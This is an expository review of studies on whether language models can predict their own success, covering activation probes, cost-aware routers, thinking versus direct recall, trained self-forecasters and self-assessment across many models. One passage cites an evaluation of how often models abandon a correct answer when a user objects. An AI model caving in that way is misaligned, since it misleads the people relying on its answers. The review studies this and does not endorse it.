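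Training a model to reason doesn't seem to improve these early predictions either. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) reports that linear probes at the last prompt token predict a problem's difficulty no better in reasoning models than in comparable ordinary ones. Probing slightly later may help. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe on activations from up to 48 tokens into the reasoning, before any answer, predicted success with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.641 for a prediction from the text of the prompt and those 48 tokens. The test had only 45 wrong answers, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

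### Programming problems and unfamiliar problems

In programming too, the linear probe predicted success better for weaker models. On the programming-contest problems in LiveCodeBench, its AUROC was 0.90 or 0.91 for two Qwen coding models that solved about 15% of the problems, but only 0.67 to 0.71 for GPT-OSS, which solved 77 to 79%. A predictor using only word frequencies reached as much as 0.86, so for the weaker models, much of the probe's performance could come from recognising easy problems by their wording.

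The probes often did worse on problems unlike those in their training data. For GPT-OSS at low reasoning effort, a probe trained on MATH scored 0.845 on MATH and 0.710 on GSM8K. A probe trained on GSM8K scored 0.761 on GSM8K and 0.662 on MATH. Lugoloobi and colleagues didn't test whether a probe trained on mathematics works for code.

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, an audit from September 2026, also found that on transfer, four simple measures of a problem beat every probe. It tested models of up to 8 billion parameters on logical proofs. The proofs followed 30 patterns of 8 to 16 steps, each written out in 20 subject areas.

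This is a serious warning, but it doesn't refute Lugoloobi and colleagues. The audit gives no figures for the comparison, and strict grading cut the share of correct conclusions from 15.7% to 5.5%, leaving few successes to learn from. A few counts also capture most of what makes a synthetic proof problem hard, while a competition problem has no equivalent that one can read off. On the AMC, the probes beat the students' ratings, which are surely a better measure of difficulty than prompt length.

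The same audit shows that a model's activations can hold information that its answers don't show. When Qwen3-0.6B had to judge whether a given conclusion was valid, it answered "yes" all 1,200 times, yet a probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964. Even in this case, the model's relative preference for "yes" over "no" gave an AUROC of 0.887 without a probe.

The audit shows that the usual standard of proof, beating word count and word frequencies on familiar problems, is not enough to establish that a probe detects a model's own chances of success. The AMC result is stronger, but those probes were trained on AMC problems, and nobody checked whether the ratings or some other measure of difficulty would have transferred better. Anyone who plans to route new kinds of problem should assume that the probes will do worse than their published scores until such a test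 shows otherwise.

### Choosing a model for each problem

Lugoloobi and colleagues built a router that could send each problem to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, or GPT-OSS at any of its three reasoning levels. Each option had its own probe. For each problem, the router picked the option with the highest value of

*p* − λ*c*

where *p* is the forecast chance of success, *c* is the option's usual cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ sets how much cost matters. Take λ = 0.2, a cheap model with *c* = 0 and an expensive one with *c* = 1. If their chances are 0.80 and 0.92, the cheap model wins by 0.80 to 0.72. If the cheap model's chance is only 0.50, the expensive one wins.

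| Strategy on the MATH test | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B for everything | 82.7% | $3.28 |
| GPT-OSS low for everything | 86.6% | $4.00 |
| GPT-OSS medium for everything | 91.4% | $11.78 |
| GPT-OSS high for everything | 92.0% | $40.00 |
| Router, λ = 0.1 | 92.1% | $12.56 |
| Router, λ = 0 | 93.1% | $26.18 |
| Perfect foresight | 95.7% | $6.44 |

With λ = 0.1, the router matched the accuracy of high reasoning at about 70% lower cost, including the cost of running every prompt through every candidate model. Using medium reasoning for every prompt would have saved about as much and lost 0.6 points of accuracy, so the 70% overstates what the forecasts contribute. A simpler router, which used only Qwen2.5-Math-7B and medium reasoning, matched medium reasoning's accuracy at 17% lower cost, which is closer to the forecasts' contribution.

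The savings also varied with the test. On the 2025 AIME, the router matched the accuracy of high reasoning at roughly a third lower cost, though with only 30 problems, one lucky choice changes the accuracy by more than three points. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was as accurate as any other option and nearly the cheapest, so there was nothing to gain from routing. The router matched the best model with λ set to 0.1 on MATH and 0.04 on AIME, but someone using it on new problems would have to choose λ without seeing the results.

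The router is limited mainly by how reliably it predicts which problems the small model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, will solve. With perfect predictions, it would have sent 87% of the MATH problems to that model, but at λ = 0.1 it sent only 40% there.

### Should a "recall" label mean "skip the thinking"?

All of these tests used problems that need reasoning. For factual questions, the evidence in 2024 favoured saving tokens by having the router tell the model to answer at once. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers between answering directly and answering after step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning raised average scores by 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, the average score was 56.8 with reasoning and 56.1 without.

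Their own tests, with 14 models and 20 datasets, showed the same pattern. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, up to 95% of the gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's output. This suggests that a router could use very little computation by looking for an equals sign, although before the model writes anything, it can check only the question.

These models reasoned in response to a prompt. The rule no longer holds for newer models, which developers have trained to reason at length. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) gave four reasoning models factual questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, without access to documents. Adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised recall by 0.8 points on average, and by 1.1 points for GPT-OSS-20B on TriviaQA.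 On MATH, the same instruction slightly lowered accuracy for three of the four models.

One point sounds negligible, but it measures the wrong thing for this purpose. The models were already thinking before Ma and Hewitt added the instruction. When they made three of the models skip their thinking, recall fell by 6.9 points on average:

| Accuracy without → with thinking | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | MATH |
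|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 45.2% → 60.1% | 24.6% → 30.7% | 25.9% → 80.9% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 41.4% → 55.1% | 23.1% → 28.0% | 71.6% → 85.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 11.8% → 12.7% | 6.8% → 7.4% | 65.5% → 64.9% |

Thinking raised Olmo's score almost as much on trivia as on competition mathematics. Some MATH scores without thinking may be high because the models could still write out their working in the answer. Even so, a router that turned off GPT-OSS's thinking on every recall question would lower its TriviaQA score by 15 points to save an average of 94 tokens per question.

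Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found two reasons why reasoning helps a model recall facts that don't need working out. The first is extra computation. When they replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its accuracy on a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA was 26.2%, against 20.6% with no reasoning. The second is that stating related facts helps the model recall the answer. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model named the wrong man when it answered directly, but got it right after listing the kings in order. However, the model can also invent related facts. Its final answer was right in 41.4% of attempts where all the intermediate facts were true and in 26.4% where at least one was false. A smaller gap remained when they compared attempts at the same question.

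Gekhman and colleagues also found that thinking helped no more on SimpleQA questions labelled as needing reasoning or several steps than on simple ones. Only about a tenth of the questions were complex, so the comparison could have missed a moderate difference. Still, the result doesn't support a router that uses the label to decide when a model should think.

How easily the model can recall the fact matters more. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could produce it when given the passage leading up to it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98% of the facts, but without thinking they couldn't reliably recall a quarter to a third of them. Recall was worse for rare facts and for questions that reversed the order of the original text, such as asking which band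 played its first gig at the Boardwalk club when the source says where Oasis first played. In models trained to reason, thinking recovered 40 to 65% of the stored facts that the model couldn't recall directly.

A better rule would forecast the model's chance of answering each question correctly with and without thinking, and use thinking only when it raises that chance enough to justify the extra computation. Lugoloobi and colleagues already train a separate probe for each reasoning level, so their method could be applied to factual questions with little change. If both forecasts are low, the model probably hasn't stored the fact, and more thinking is unlikely to help much. Calderon and colleagues found that thinking recovered at most a fifth of the facts that a model hadn't stored.

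## Training a model to forecast its own accuracy

The obvious way to teach a model to forecast its success is to train it on its own record of right and wrong answers, as Kadavath and colleagues did for trivia. This improves the forecasts a great deal, but what the model learns is less clear. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, found that on unfamiliar topics it mostly learns to report how strongly it favours one answer, whether or not that answer is right.

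The experiments used ten small open models and multiple-choice questions in medicine, arithmetic and the mixed academic subjects of MMLU-Pro. Each model had to answer immediately with a single letter. The forecaster was a copy of the same model with a small set of extra trainable weights and a linear probe on its final activations. Given the question and the options, it was trained to predict the probability that the original model would put on the correct option. This training left the copy unable to answer questions, so a working system would need to add the extra weights when forecasting and remove them when answering.

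To test the forecasts on new topics, Yax and colleagues kept whole topics out of training. In medicine, they trained on 18 subjects, including surgery and pharmacology, and tested on ophthalmology, physiology and skin. In arithmetic, they tested on multiplying a number of up to five digits by a single digit, and trained on longer multiplications and on addition and subtraction of every length.

### Accuracy and output consistency

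Accuracy in this experiment is the probability that the model puts on the correct option, so it can take any value from 0 to 1. Output consistency measures how strongly the model favours some option, right or wrong:

consistency = 1 − *H* / log *M*

Here *M* is the number of options, *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gives option *i*, and *H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ is the entropy of those probabilities. Entropy is 0 when one option has all the probability and log *M* when all options are equally likely, so consistency ranges from 0 for an even spread to 1 for complete certainty.

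Suppose a model puts 95% on a wrong option and splits the other 5% equally among the remaining three. Its accuracy is below 0.02. With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.25 and log 4 is 1.39, which gives a consistency of 0.82. The consistency would be the same if the 95% were on the correct option.

| Probabilities over four options | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 95% on the correct option | 0.95 | 0.82 |
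| 95% on a wrong option | 0.02 | 0.82 |
| 50% on the correct option, 50% on a wrong one | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 25% on each option | 0.25 | 0 |

Consistency is a good substitute for accuracy as long as the model is usually right when it strongly favours an option. It fails when the model strongly favours a wrong one.

### From 0.04 to 0.73

Before training, Yax and colleagues asked each model to state its chance of being right as a percentage. These percentages had an average correlation of only 0.04 with accuracy on the test topics. After training, the average rose to 0.73, and the correlation increased for every model on every dataset.

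Training may not account for the whole increase, because the method of reading the forecast also changed from a stated number to a probe, and probes did better even on Kale's unaltered models. The stated forecasts were also at a disadvantage because chat models received plain text instead of their usual chat format and had five tokens to reply. Yax and colleagues acknowledge the change of method and point out that an untrained probe would give arbitrary numbers. A fairer comparison would be to train a probe on the original model's activations without changing its weights, then measure how much the extra weights add.

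### Medicine and arithmetic

The trained forecasts behaved very differently on medical questions and on arithmetic. These are the correlations for Qwen3.5-9B, with the probe at the end of the network and, in a separate training run, halfway through:

| Correlation of the forecast | Medicine | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| With accuracy, final layer | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| With consistency, final layer | 0.94 | 0.84 |
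| With accuracy, middle layer | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| With consistency, middle layer | 0.88 | 0.88 |

On medical questions, the forecast was about right when the model reliably answered correctly, but far too high for many questions that it reliably answered wrongly. The forecast also never fell below 25%, the score from guessing, although accuracy on many questions was close to zero. We would expect this if the forecast reflected how strongly the model favours an option but not whether that option is correct. Its lowest value would then be 25%, for questions where the model favours all the options equally.

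On arithmetic, the final-layer forecast was also low for consistent errors. Across the ten models, forecasts on arithmetic correlated more strongly with accuracy than with consistency, by 0.27 on average. On medicine and MMLU-Pro, they correlated more strongly with consistency, by 0.12.

A probe at the final layer might be reading the option probabilities, which the model computes from the same activations. The middle-layer results are evidence against this, because forecasts from those layers still tracked consistency on medicine questions. But the prompt lists the options and the answer is a single letter, so the model may already have chosen an option by the middle layers. Open-ended questions would be a harder test.

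### Calculation or similar training questions

Yax and colleagues attribute the results to how similar the test questions were to the training questions, rather than to an ability to foresee mistakes in calculation but not in recall. They argue that the arithmetic test questions were much closer to the training questions than ophthalmology is to surgery.

The paper's best evidence comes from testing each forecaster on the other datasets. Forecasters trained on medicine or MMLU-Pro tracked consistency even on arithmetic. Those trained on arithmetic tracked accuracy on arithmetic but consistency on the other subjects. So a forecast isn't necessarily accurate just because the question needs calculation.

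Forecasts can also follow accuracy on factual questions. Early in training, forecasts for the medical and MMLU-Pro training questions followed consistency. After many repetitions of these questions, the forecasts matched accuracy almost perfectly, but only on the training questions, apparently because the forecaster had memorised how the model did on each one.

For each of 38,581 test questions, Yax and colleagues also measured the average distance in meaning to the 100 nearest training questions. As the distance grew, the forecasts moved from accuracy towards consistency, with a correlation of 0.49. This evidence is weaker than the number of questions suggests, because 24,000 of them were arithmetic and the trend may largely reflect the difference between arithmetic and other questions. When the probe was placed halfway through the network, the correlation was only 0.07.

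Similarity also doesn't fully explain the 0.99. Yax and colleagues suggest that the forecaster learns how well the model does on a familiar topic, much as an outside observer could. But the arithmetic test has only one topic, multiplication by a single digit, and about 90% of the numbers to be multiplied have five digits. Someone who knew only that Qwen3.5-9B scores 45% on such questions would give every question the same forecast, which couldn't rank them.

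The forecaster therefore had information about individual questions. It may have learned which multipliers cause errors, or it may have learned to find the correct product among the options, so that it could detect when the original model favoured a wrong one. Yax and colleagues don't test the second explanation. If it is right, calculation and recall do differ, because a forecaster can check a product by working it out, but a forecaster copied from a model that has stored a wrong fact will probably retrieve the same wrong fact.

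A better test would hold out individual medical questions instead of whole subjects, so that a new question about the eye would have many similar ones in the training data. If the forecasts still followed consistency, similar training questions would not be enough for recall.

### A forecast without training

Grading tens of thousands of answers takes a lot of work, and the forecaster may need new graded answers for each subject. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Chen, de Melo and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called Internal Confidence that needs no training. It prompts the model to reply "Yes" or "No" to whether it can answer a question accurately, then compares the probabilities of the two words without generating a reply. It makes this comparison at every layer for the last few tokens of the prompt and averages the results, giving most weight to the final layer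 and token.

| AUROC, final "Yes" probability → Internal Confidence | TriviaQA | SciQ | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi, 3.8B | 0.649 → 0.647 | 0.613 → 0.607 | 0.533 → 0.539 |
| Llama, 8B | 0.554 → 0.687 | 0.584 → 0.581 | 0.526 → 0.657 |
| Qwen, 14B | 0.678 → 0.719 | 0.600 → 0.626 | 0.550 → 0.668 |

The averaging helped the two larger models, most of all on word problems, and made almost no difference to Phi. But on GSM8K, self-assessment seems to add little over predictive entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty that Chen and colleagues adapted to use only the question. Predictive entropy had an AUROC of 0.636 for Phi, 0.661 for Llama and 0.664 for Qwen, which is much better than Internal Confidence for Phi and about as good for the other two.

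The method's main advantage is speed. For Qwen on GSM8K, it took 0.3 seconds per question, while eight methods that first generate at least one answer took between 10 and 181 seconds. Only one of the eight had a higher AUROC (0.685).

However, its scores are not reliable as probabilities. On TriviaQA with Qwen, its calibration error was 0.265, compared with 0.035 for a plain average over the same layers and tokens. Anyone who wants to send low-scoring questions to a search engine would still need some graded answers to choose the cutoff.

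### Learning from judgements made after the answer

Kale's models estimated their success more accurately after answering than before. Kale tried to get some of that benefit in advance with a method called future confidence distillation. A teacher probe learns to predict correctness from activations recorded after the model has answered. A second predictor then learns to reproduce the teacher's probabilities from activations recorded before the answer. After training, only the second predictor runs.

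| Average AUROC over five open models | Ordinary probe before answering | Distilled forecast | Probe after answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 0.696 | 0.731 | 0.756 |
| Logic | 0.628 | 0.696 | 0.722 |
| Mathematics | 0.634 | 0.652 | 0.668 |

By these averages, the distilled forecast closes more than half of the gap in every domain. Kale reports a lower figure for mathematics, 32%, which may come from averaging each model's percentage. Judging after the answer takes 2.2 to 2.5 times as much computation as judging before it.

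The distilled predictor uses no information that an ordinary pre-answer probe lacks, so the improvement must come from how it is trained. One likely reason is that the teacher's probabilities are less noisy than grades. If a model guesses correctly, the grade is just "right", but the teacher might give the answer a 60% chance of being correct. The predictor can learn from this that the question was doubtful.

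When both were trained on only 25 examples, the distilled forecast was better calibrated on average than an ordinary probe. But its teacher had learned from the full training set, so the method still needs many more than 25 graded answers. The forecasts also worked on new datasets of the same kind, but Kale found no reliable benefit when they were moved between facts, logic and mathematics. Distillation also copies the teacher's mistakes, so if the teacher rates a confident error as probably correct, the forecast is trained to do the same.

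### Training the model's own "yes" or "no"

A probe requires access to activations, which users of commercial models don't have. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) trained models to say more accurately whether they know something. The researchers asked a model each TriviaQA question and, in a separate conversation, asked whether it knew the answer, so it couldn't judge an answer it had already written.

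Their method, an evolution strategy, makes many copies of a model with small random changes to the weights, scores each copy on both conversations, and moves the model towards the changes that scored well. A copy gets one point for a correct answer and another if its "yes" or "no" about knowing the answer matches whether it answered correctly. Without the point for a correct answer, a model could get a perfect score by answering every question wrongly and always saying that it didn't know.

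Park and colleagues scored the judgements with a version of d′, the measure that Reder and Ritter used for people. Training raised the scores of five open models from between 0.04 and 0.64 to between 0.89 and 1.02. For the three Qwen models among them, the AUROC after training was about 0.75. Without this training, GPT-5.2 scored 0.94, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.95 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.68. Gemini's judgements matched its results on 91% of questions, but answering "yes" every time would have matched on 93%, the share it answered correctly. Claude was right on 82% of the questions where its judgement was "no", meaning that it didn't know the answer, so a system that searched after every "no" would make many unnecessary searches.

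To check that the judgements don't depend on familiar wording, Park and colleagues taught a small Qwen model half of a set of questions and answers about invented events. Its accuracy on the set rose from 1% to 52%. They then trained its judgements on TriviaQA alone, and d′ on the invented events rose from 0.20 to 0.65. So the judgements extend to facts the model learned recently.

Park and colleagues conclude that this rules out familiarity, but the model was trained on the questions together with their answers. An accuracy close to 50% suggests that it mostly knew the answers to the half it was trained on, and it could have recognised those questions without checking for an answer. Schunn and colleagues avoided this confound in people by showing them problems repeatedly without the answers. The equivalent here would be to train the model on the other half of the questions without their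 answers. If it then answered "yes" to those as well, familiarity would explain the result.

### Facts that a model misremembers

A warning about recall is most useful when a model has learned a wrong fact and will output it confidently. Its answers are highly consistent in this case, so a forecast that tracks consistency gives no warning.

Suppose a model answers 100 factual questions with four options each. It has learned the right answer to 60 and a wrong answer, just as firmly, to 16. It picks at random on the other 24 and gets 6 of them right, for a total of 66 right and 34 wrong. A forecast based on consistency gives the same high score to all 76 firm answers and the same low score to all 24 guesses. Its AUROC is 0.72, in the range that these methods achieve on facts, but it gives a high score to all 16 of the firm wrong answers, which are nearly half of the errors.

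If a search engine corrects every low-scoring answer, accuracy rises from 66% to 84%. The remaining errors have the same score as the facts the model knows, so the system could only catch them by looking up all 100 answers. A test restricted to answers the model strongly favours would show this weakness, since the AUROC there would be 0.5.

Yax and colleagues suspect that a model may be unable to detect such errors itself, because its training text contains mistakes and it can learn a false claim as firmly as a true one. But Lindsey and colleagues found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku wrongly credited Karpathy with a paper, its known-answer features were less active than for a fact it had learned. A model's activations may therefore sometimes differ between a false memory and a true one, even when its answers sound equally certain. This is only one example, though, and the medical forecasts were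 made with access to the activations and still rated many consistent errors far too high.

A low forecast score is a good reason to look a fact up. When a mistake would be serious, a high score is weak grounds for skipping that check until the forecast has passed a test on wrong answers the model gives confidently.

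## Asking twenty models whether they can answer without help

People who can't read a model's activations can still ask it whether it will be able to answer. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting asked 20 models this and tested whether each reply reflected that model's own abilities or those of language models in general. The difference matters for a system that chooses between models. If a "yes" from Claude means only that the question is easy for any model, it isn't a reason to choose Claude over Gemini.

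### Taking away the passage

The models ranged from Claude 3 Haiku, an older small model, to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Moran and Whiting took questions from six benchmarks and asked each model whether it could answer them without some material that would help. Each model wrote a brief explanation, then replied yes or no.

| Benchmark | What the model saw | What it had to do without |
|---|---|---|
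| SQuAD | A question about a Wikipedia passage | The passage |
| MMLU-Pro | A question | The answer options |
| LegalBench | A question and part of a contract | A formal definition |
| MATH | A competition problem | A worked solution |
| Omni-MATH | An olympiad problem | A worked solution |
| SciCode | A scientific programming task | Background facts and formulas |

SQuAD comes closest to testing whether an answer depends on stored facts. It is normally a reading test, in which the model finds the answer in a passage. Without the passage, the model needs to have stored the fact, so asking whether it can answer "without any additional information" is nearly the same as asking whether it remembers. On mathematics questions, the model isn't given a derivation, so it has to judge whether it can produce one itself.

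The replies are an inexact measure of whether a question needs recall or reasoning. They predict whether the model will succeed but not how, so a model that replies "yes" to a MATH problem may simply remember the solution. Some SQuAD questions also make little sense without their passage. If a question asks how many people attended "the meeting", any model can reply "no" just from reading the question.

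### One scale, different thresholds

Two models can disagree about a question because they estimate its difficulty differently, or because they estimate it the same way but have different confidence thresholds for replying "yes".

To separate these, Moran and Whiting assumed that each model has a hidden signal for every question and replies "yes" when the signal is above the model's own threshold. They estimated how closely each pair of models' hidden signals agree using the tetrachoric correlation, which is calculated from how often both models reply "yes" and how often each does so overall. If two models share a scale, nearly all their disagreements go one way, with the model that has the lower threshold replying "yes" and the other "no". They then used factor analysis to estimate how much of the variation across all 20 models a single shared scale could explain.

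A shared scale doesn't rule out self-knowledge, so the researchers also compared every pair of models. They checked whether the model that was more confident on a question also did better on it.

Suppose models A and B estimate the same ease for each of four questions, but A replies "yes" when the estimate is above 0.3 and B only when it is above 0.8.

| Question | How easy it looks | A's reply | B's reply | A's result | B's result | Confidence, A minus B | Result, A minus B |
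|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | yes | yes | right | right | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.7 | yes | no | wrong | right | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | 0.4 | yes | no | right | wrong | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.2 | no | no | wrong | wrong | 0 | 0 |

The test uses Kendall's τ, which compares the last two columns for every pair of questions. It is 1 if they always rise and fall together, −1 if they always move in opposite directions, and 0 if there is no overall relationship. Here, the columns move in the same direction between questions 1 and 3 and between 3 and 4, but in opposite directions between 1 and 2 and between 2 and 4, so τ is 0. A was more confident on two questions and did better on only one of them. If each model had replied "yes" to exactly the questions it got right, τ would have been 1.

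Models can also score well without any such self-knowledge. If A had got the first three questions right and B only the first, the same replies would give a τ of 1, but only because A is both more accurate and more willing. Moran and Whiting therefore repeated the test on pairs of models with similar accuracy.

### Whose performance do the replies predict?

On factual questions, the models mostly shared one scale. The largest factor explained 55% of the variation in the hidden signals on SQuAD and 48% on MMLU-Pro, while the second explained 29% and 17%. This was less true on LegalBench, where the two largest factors explained similar shares (36% and 31%).

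The models tend to find the same questions hard, so sharing a confidence scale could be sensible. But that scale matched actual difficulty only loosely. On SQuAD, the correlation between confidence and difficulty was 0.59 over all questions and 0.23 on questions where the models disagreed in both their replies and their results. Part of that drop comes from removing the easiest and hardest questions, which lowers most correlations.

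In the pairwise test, τ averaged only 0.037 on SQuAD and 0.025 on Omni-MATH. Among models of similar accuracy, it disappeared on every benchmark except MATH. Moran and Whiting conclude that Claude's self-assessments are as likely to describe Gemini's performance as its own.

For each benchmark, they also asked one or two typical models the same question 20 times and used the share of "yes" replies to predict success. They compared this with the average of all the models' single replies, and with a simple classifier that counted features of the question and the model's explanation, such as length and hedging words.

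| AUROC for predicting success | The model's own 20 replies | Average of all models' replies | Classifier on question and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, Claude 3 Haiku | 0.622 | 0.750 | 0.657 |
| SQuAD, GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.751 | 0.683 |
| MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o | 0.632 | 0.630 | 0.706 |
| LegalBench, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.474 | 0.532 | 0.788 |
| MATH, GPT-4o | 0.630 | 0.742 | 0.703 |
| Omni-MATH, Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.664 | 0.728 | 0.619 |
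| SciCode, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.590 | 0.657 | 0.539 |

The average of all the models did better in six of the seven rows. This is weaker evidence than it looks because averaging cancels out individual models' errors, so the average could do better even if each model judged itself more accurately than any other single model did. The classifier also had an advantage because it learned from graded answers. Still, its result on LegalBench shows that a model's explanation can contain signs that it will answer wrongly, even when its final "yes" or "no" doesn't reflect them. Longer explanations tended to precede wrong answers.

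Single yes-or-no replies are a crude measure and could miss a small amount of self-knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues found some self-knowledge in trained forecasts, although there too most of the information was common to both models. Probes on activations also often outperform stated confidence. Moran and Whiting show that a yes-or-no reply contains too little information about the individual model to help choose between two equally good ones. It may still help decide whether to look up an answer, because a question that is hard for most models is probably hard for the model being asked.

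### When the model solves the problem first

On MATH, τ averaged 0.072, exceeded 0.3 in several pairs, and stayed about the same when the models were equally accurate. This apparent self-knowledge came from pairs that combined a model trained to reason with one that wasn't, where the median τ was 0.129. Pairs of two reasoning models showed no significant effect, and neither did pairs of two models without that training.

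The reason was clear from the explanations, in which reasoning models often solved the problem and then used the result to decide whether they could solve it. Moran and Whiting detected this with a simple rule that required at least three of five signs: phrases such as "which gives", mathematical notation, words for calculation, numbered steps, and a length above 120 words. They had no hand-labelled examples to test the rule on, but they read samples of what it flagged, and the difference between the two kinds of model was large.

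They say that two reasoning models should show no effect if both are calculating, which is puzzling. If a model can predict how it will do by attempting the question, two models that both attempt it should be easy to tell apart. Perhaps both usually reach an answer, right or wrong, and reply "yes" almost every time, which would leave few differences to measure.

Solving the problem first is cheating if the aim is to find out whether a model can judge an ability without using it, which is how Moran and Whiting define their target. The reply is also no longer a forecast, since the reasoning has already happened. Asking then loses much of its purpose, because a system that has already worked out a solution may as well keep it.

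Trying to answer a question is still quite a reasonable way to find out whether one can. Koriat argues that people judge whether they know something by trying to remember it, and Reder and Ritter had to impose a limit of 850 milliseconds to get a judgement before the attempt. A short attempt also uses few resources compared with consulting an expert or writing a very long chain of reasoning. Alkiek and colleagues' best system always wrote a quick answer before deciding whether to reason at length.

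An attempt probably helps less with recall, because getting stuck can expose a faulty derivation, but a wrong fact comes with no such warning.

### Does a model have privileged access to itself?

Privileged access means knowing something about oneself that an outside observer with the same evidence could not work out. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) found evidence that models have some privileged access. They asked models to predict details of replies the models hadn't given, such as the second character of their answer to a certain prompt, without writing any reasoning first.

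Untrained models predicted their own behaviour no better than always guessing the most common reply would. Binder and colleagues then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, which raised GPT-4o's accuracy on new datasets from 32.6% to 49.4%. In the main test, they trained Llama 70B to predict itself and GPT-4o to predict Llama, using the same number and mix of examples. Llama predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o did, although GPT-4o is the stronger model. When further training changed a model's behaviour, its predictions followed the change. But the models struggled to predict anything about long outputs, such as stories.

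Binder and colleagues suggest that the model silently works out what it would reply and then reads off the second character. That would be a hidden version of solving the problem in the explanation. Predicting an answer is also different from knowing whether it is right, which is the kind of self-knowledge Moran and Whiting looked for. For example, Mistral 7B gave 1892 as A. A. Milne's birth year. It could correctly predict that the third digit of its answer would be 9 without detecting that the digit should be 8.

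Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that GPT-4o may have predicted Llama badly because the two models are so different. A fairer comparison would use a predictor almost identical to Llama. They tested 21 open models without training them to predict their own behavior. Some of these models differed only in the random numbers that started their training.

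For pairs of sentences that differ in grammar, Song and colleagues measured which sentence each model found more probable, then asked it which was better English. If a model has privileged access, its stated preferences should match its own probabilities better than those of a very similar model, but they didn't. The more alike two models were, the better one's statements matched the other's probabilities, and being the same model added nothing beyond that similarity. The result was the same for questions about the next word in a text. This counts against models having privileged access without being trained for it, but leaves open whether Binder and colleagues' training can create some.

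Newer and larger models don't seem to predict their own behaviour any better. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, to predict how they would behave in nine evaluations, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user objected. Even when the models saw the exact test questions, their predictions had an average correlation of only 0.24 with their behaviour. When the same models were asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead, the correlation was 0.28.

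One of the nine evaluations measured ability across academic subjects. The models' predictions about themselves reached 0.43 on this test, and their predictions about AI in general reached 0.40. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliable variation in ability was specific to a model, since largely the same subjects are hard for all models, so self-knowledge could add very little. But on two evaluations of whether models follow company policies, most of the variation was specific to each model, and the models still predicted their own performance badly.

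### What counts as introspection

Some of this disagreement is about definitions. Take a model that correctly replies "yes" when someone asks whether it can multiply 47 by 83.

If the model wrote out the multiplication before replying, its reply still counts as introspection under the definition in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), which requires only that the model's internal states or processes cause the content of the report. That definition would also cover a model that generates several answers and judges its uncertainty by how much they differ. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter definition, which requires the internal state to influence the report within the model, without passing through text the model has written.

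If the model did the multiplication silently, the reply meets that condition but may fail others. Binder and colleagues would accept it only if a stronger model, given the first model's training data, could not have given the same report. They exclude facts such as the second digit of 9 × 4, which many models can work out. Song and colleagues instead compare the model with a nearly identical one.

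Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, think introspection requires both privileged access and a representation *about* the model's own internal state. A model uses its activations to decide whether a film review is positive, but nobody would call that introspection. By the same reasoning, a model that silently simulates its answer is only doing the task again.

A router needs a model's replies to predict that model's success better than the question's wording or another model's reply would. Models' yes-or-no replies rarely do this without training. The replies don't have to meet the strictest of these definitions to be useful for routing.

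### Asking about effort

Other questions may also predict failure better than "Can you answer this?" In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models answer questions from 38 tasks and then rate each attempt from 1 to 10 on seven qualities, including confidence, ability, effort and pleasantness. On average, the best single rating predicted failure with an AUROC 7 to 10 points higher than confidence did. Part of that gap comes from picking the best of seven ratings after seeing the results, but the best rating was usually effort or ability, so luck alone is a poor explanation.

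Models' effort ratings were usually the best predictor of failure on tasks that needed complex reasoning, while their confidence and ability ratings were more often the best on tasks that needed recall. This makes sense because retrieving a wrong fact takes no more effort than retrieving a right one. Models also reported more effort on tasks that call for slow, deliberate thinking, so asking about effort may indirectly reveal some information about the type of question.

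The models gave these ratings after answering, when they could look back at their own working. Bhattacharyya and colleagues ran a smaller test in which models reflected on one of these qualities before answering and could then decline to answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 28.2% of the hard questions right when it had to answer them all. On the questions it chose to answer, it got 35.2% right after reflecting on confidence and 39.4% after reflecting on effort. It also got better at choosing which questions to answer, so the improvement didn't come only from declining more often. Reflecting on effort worked as well as reflecting on confidence for GPT-5.2 mini, and slightly less well for Llama 3.3 70B.

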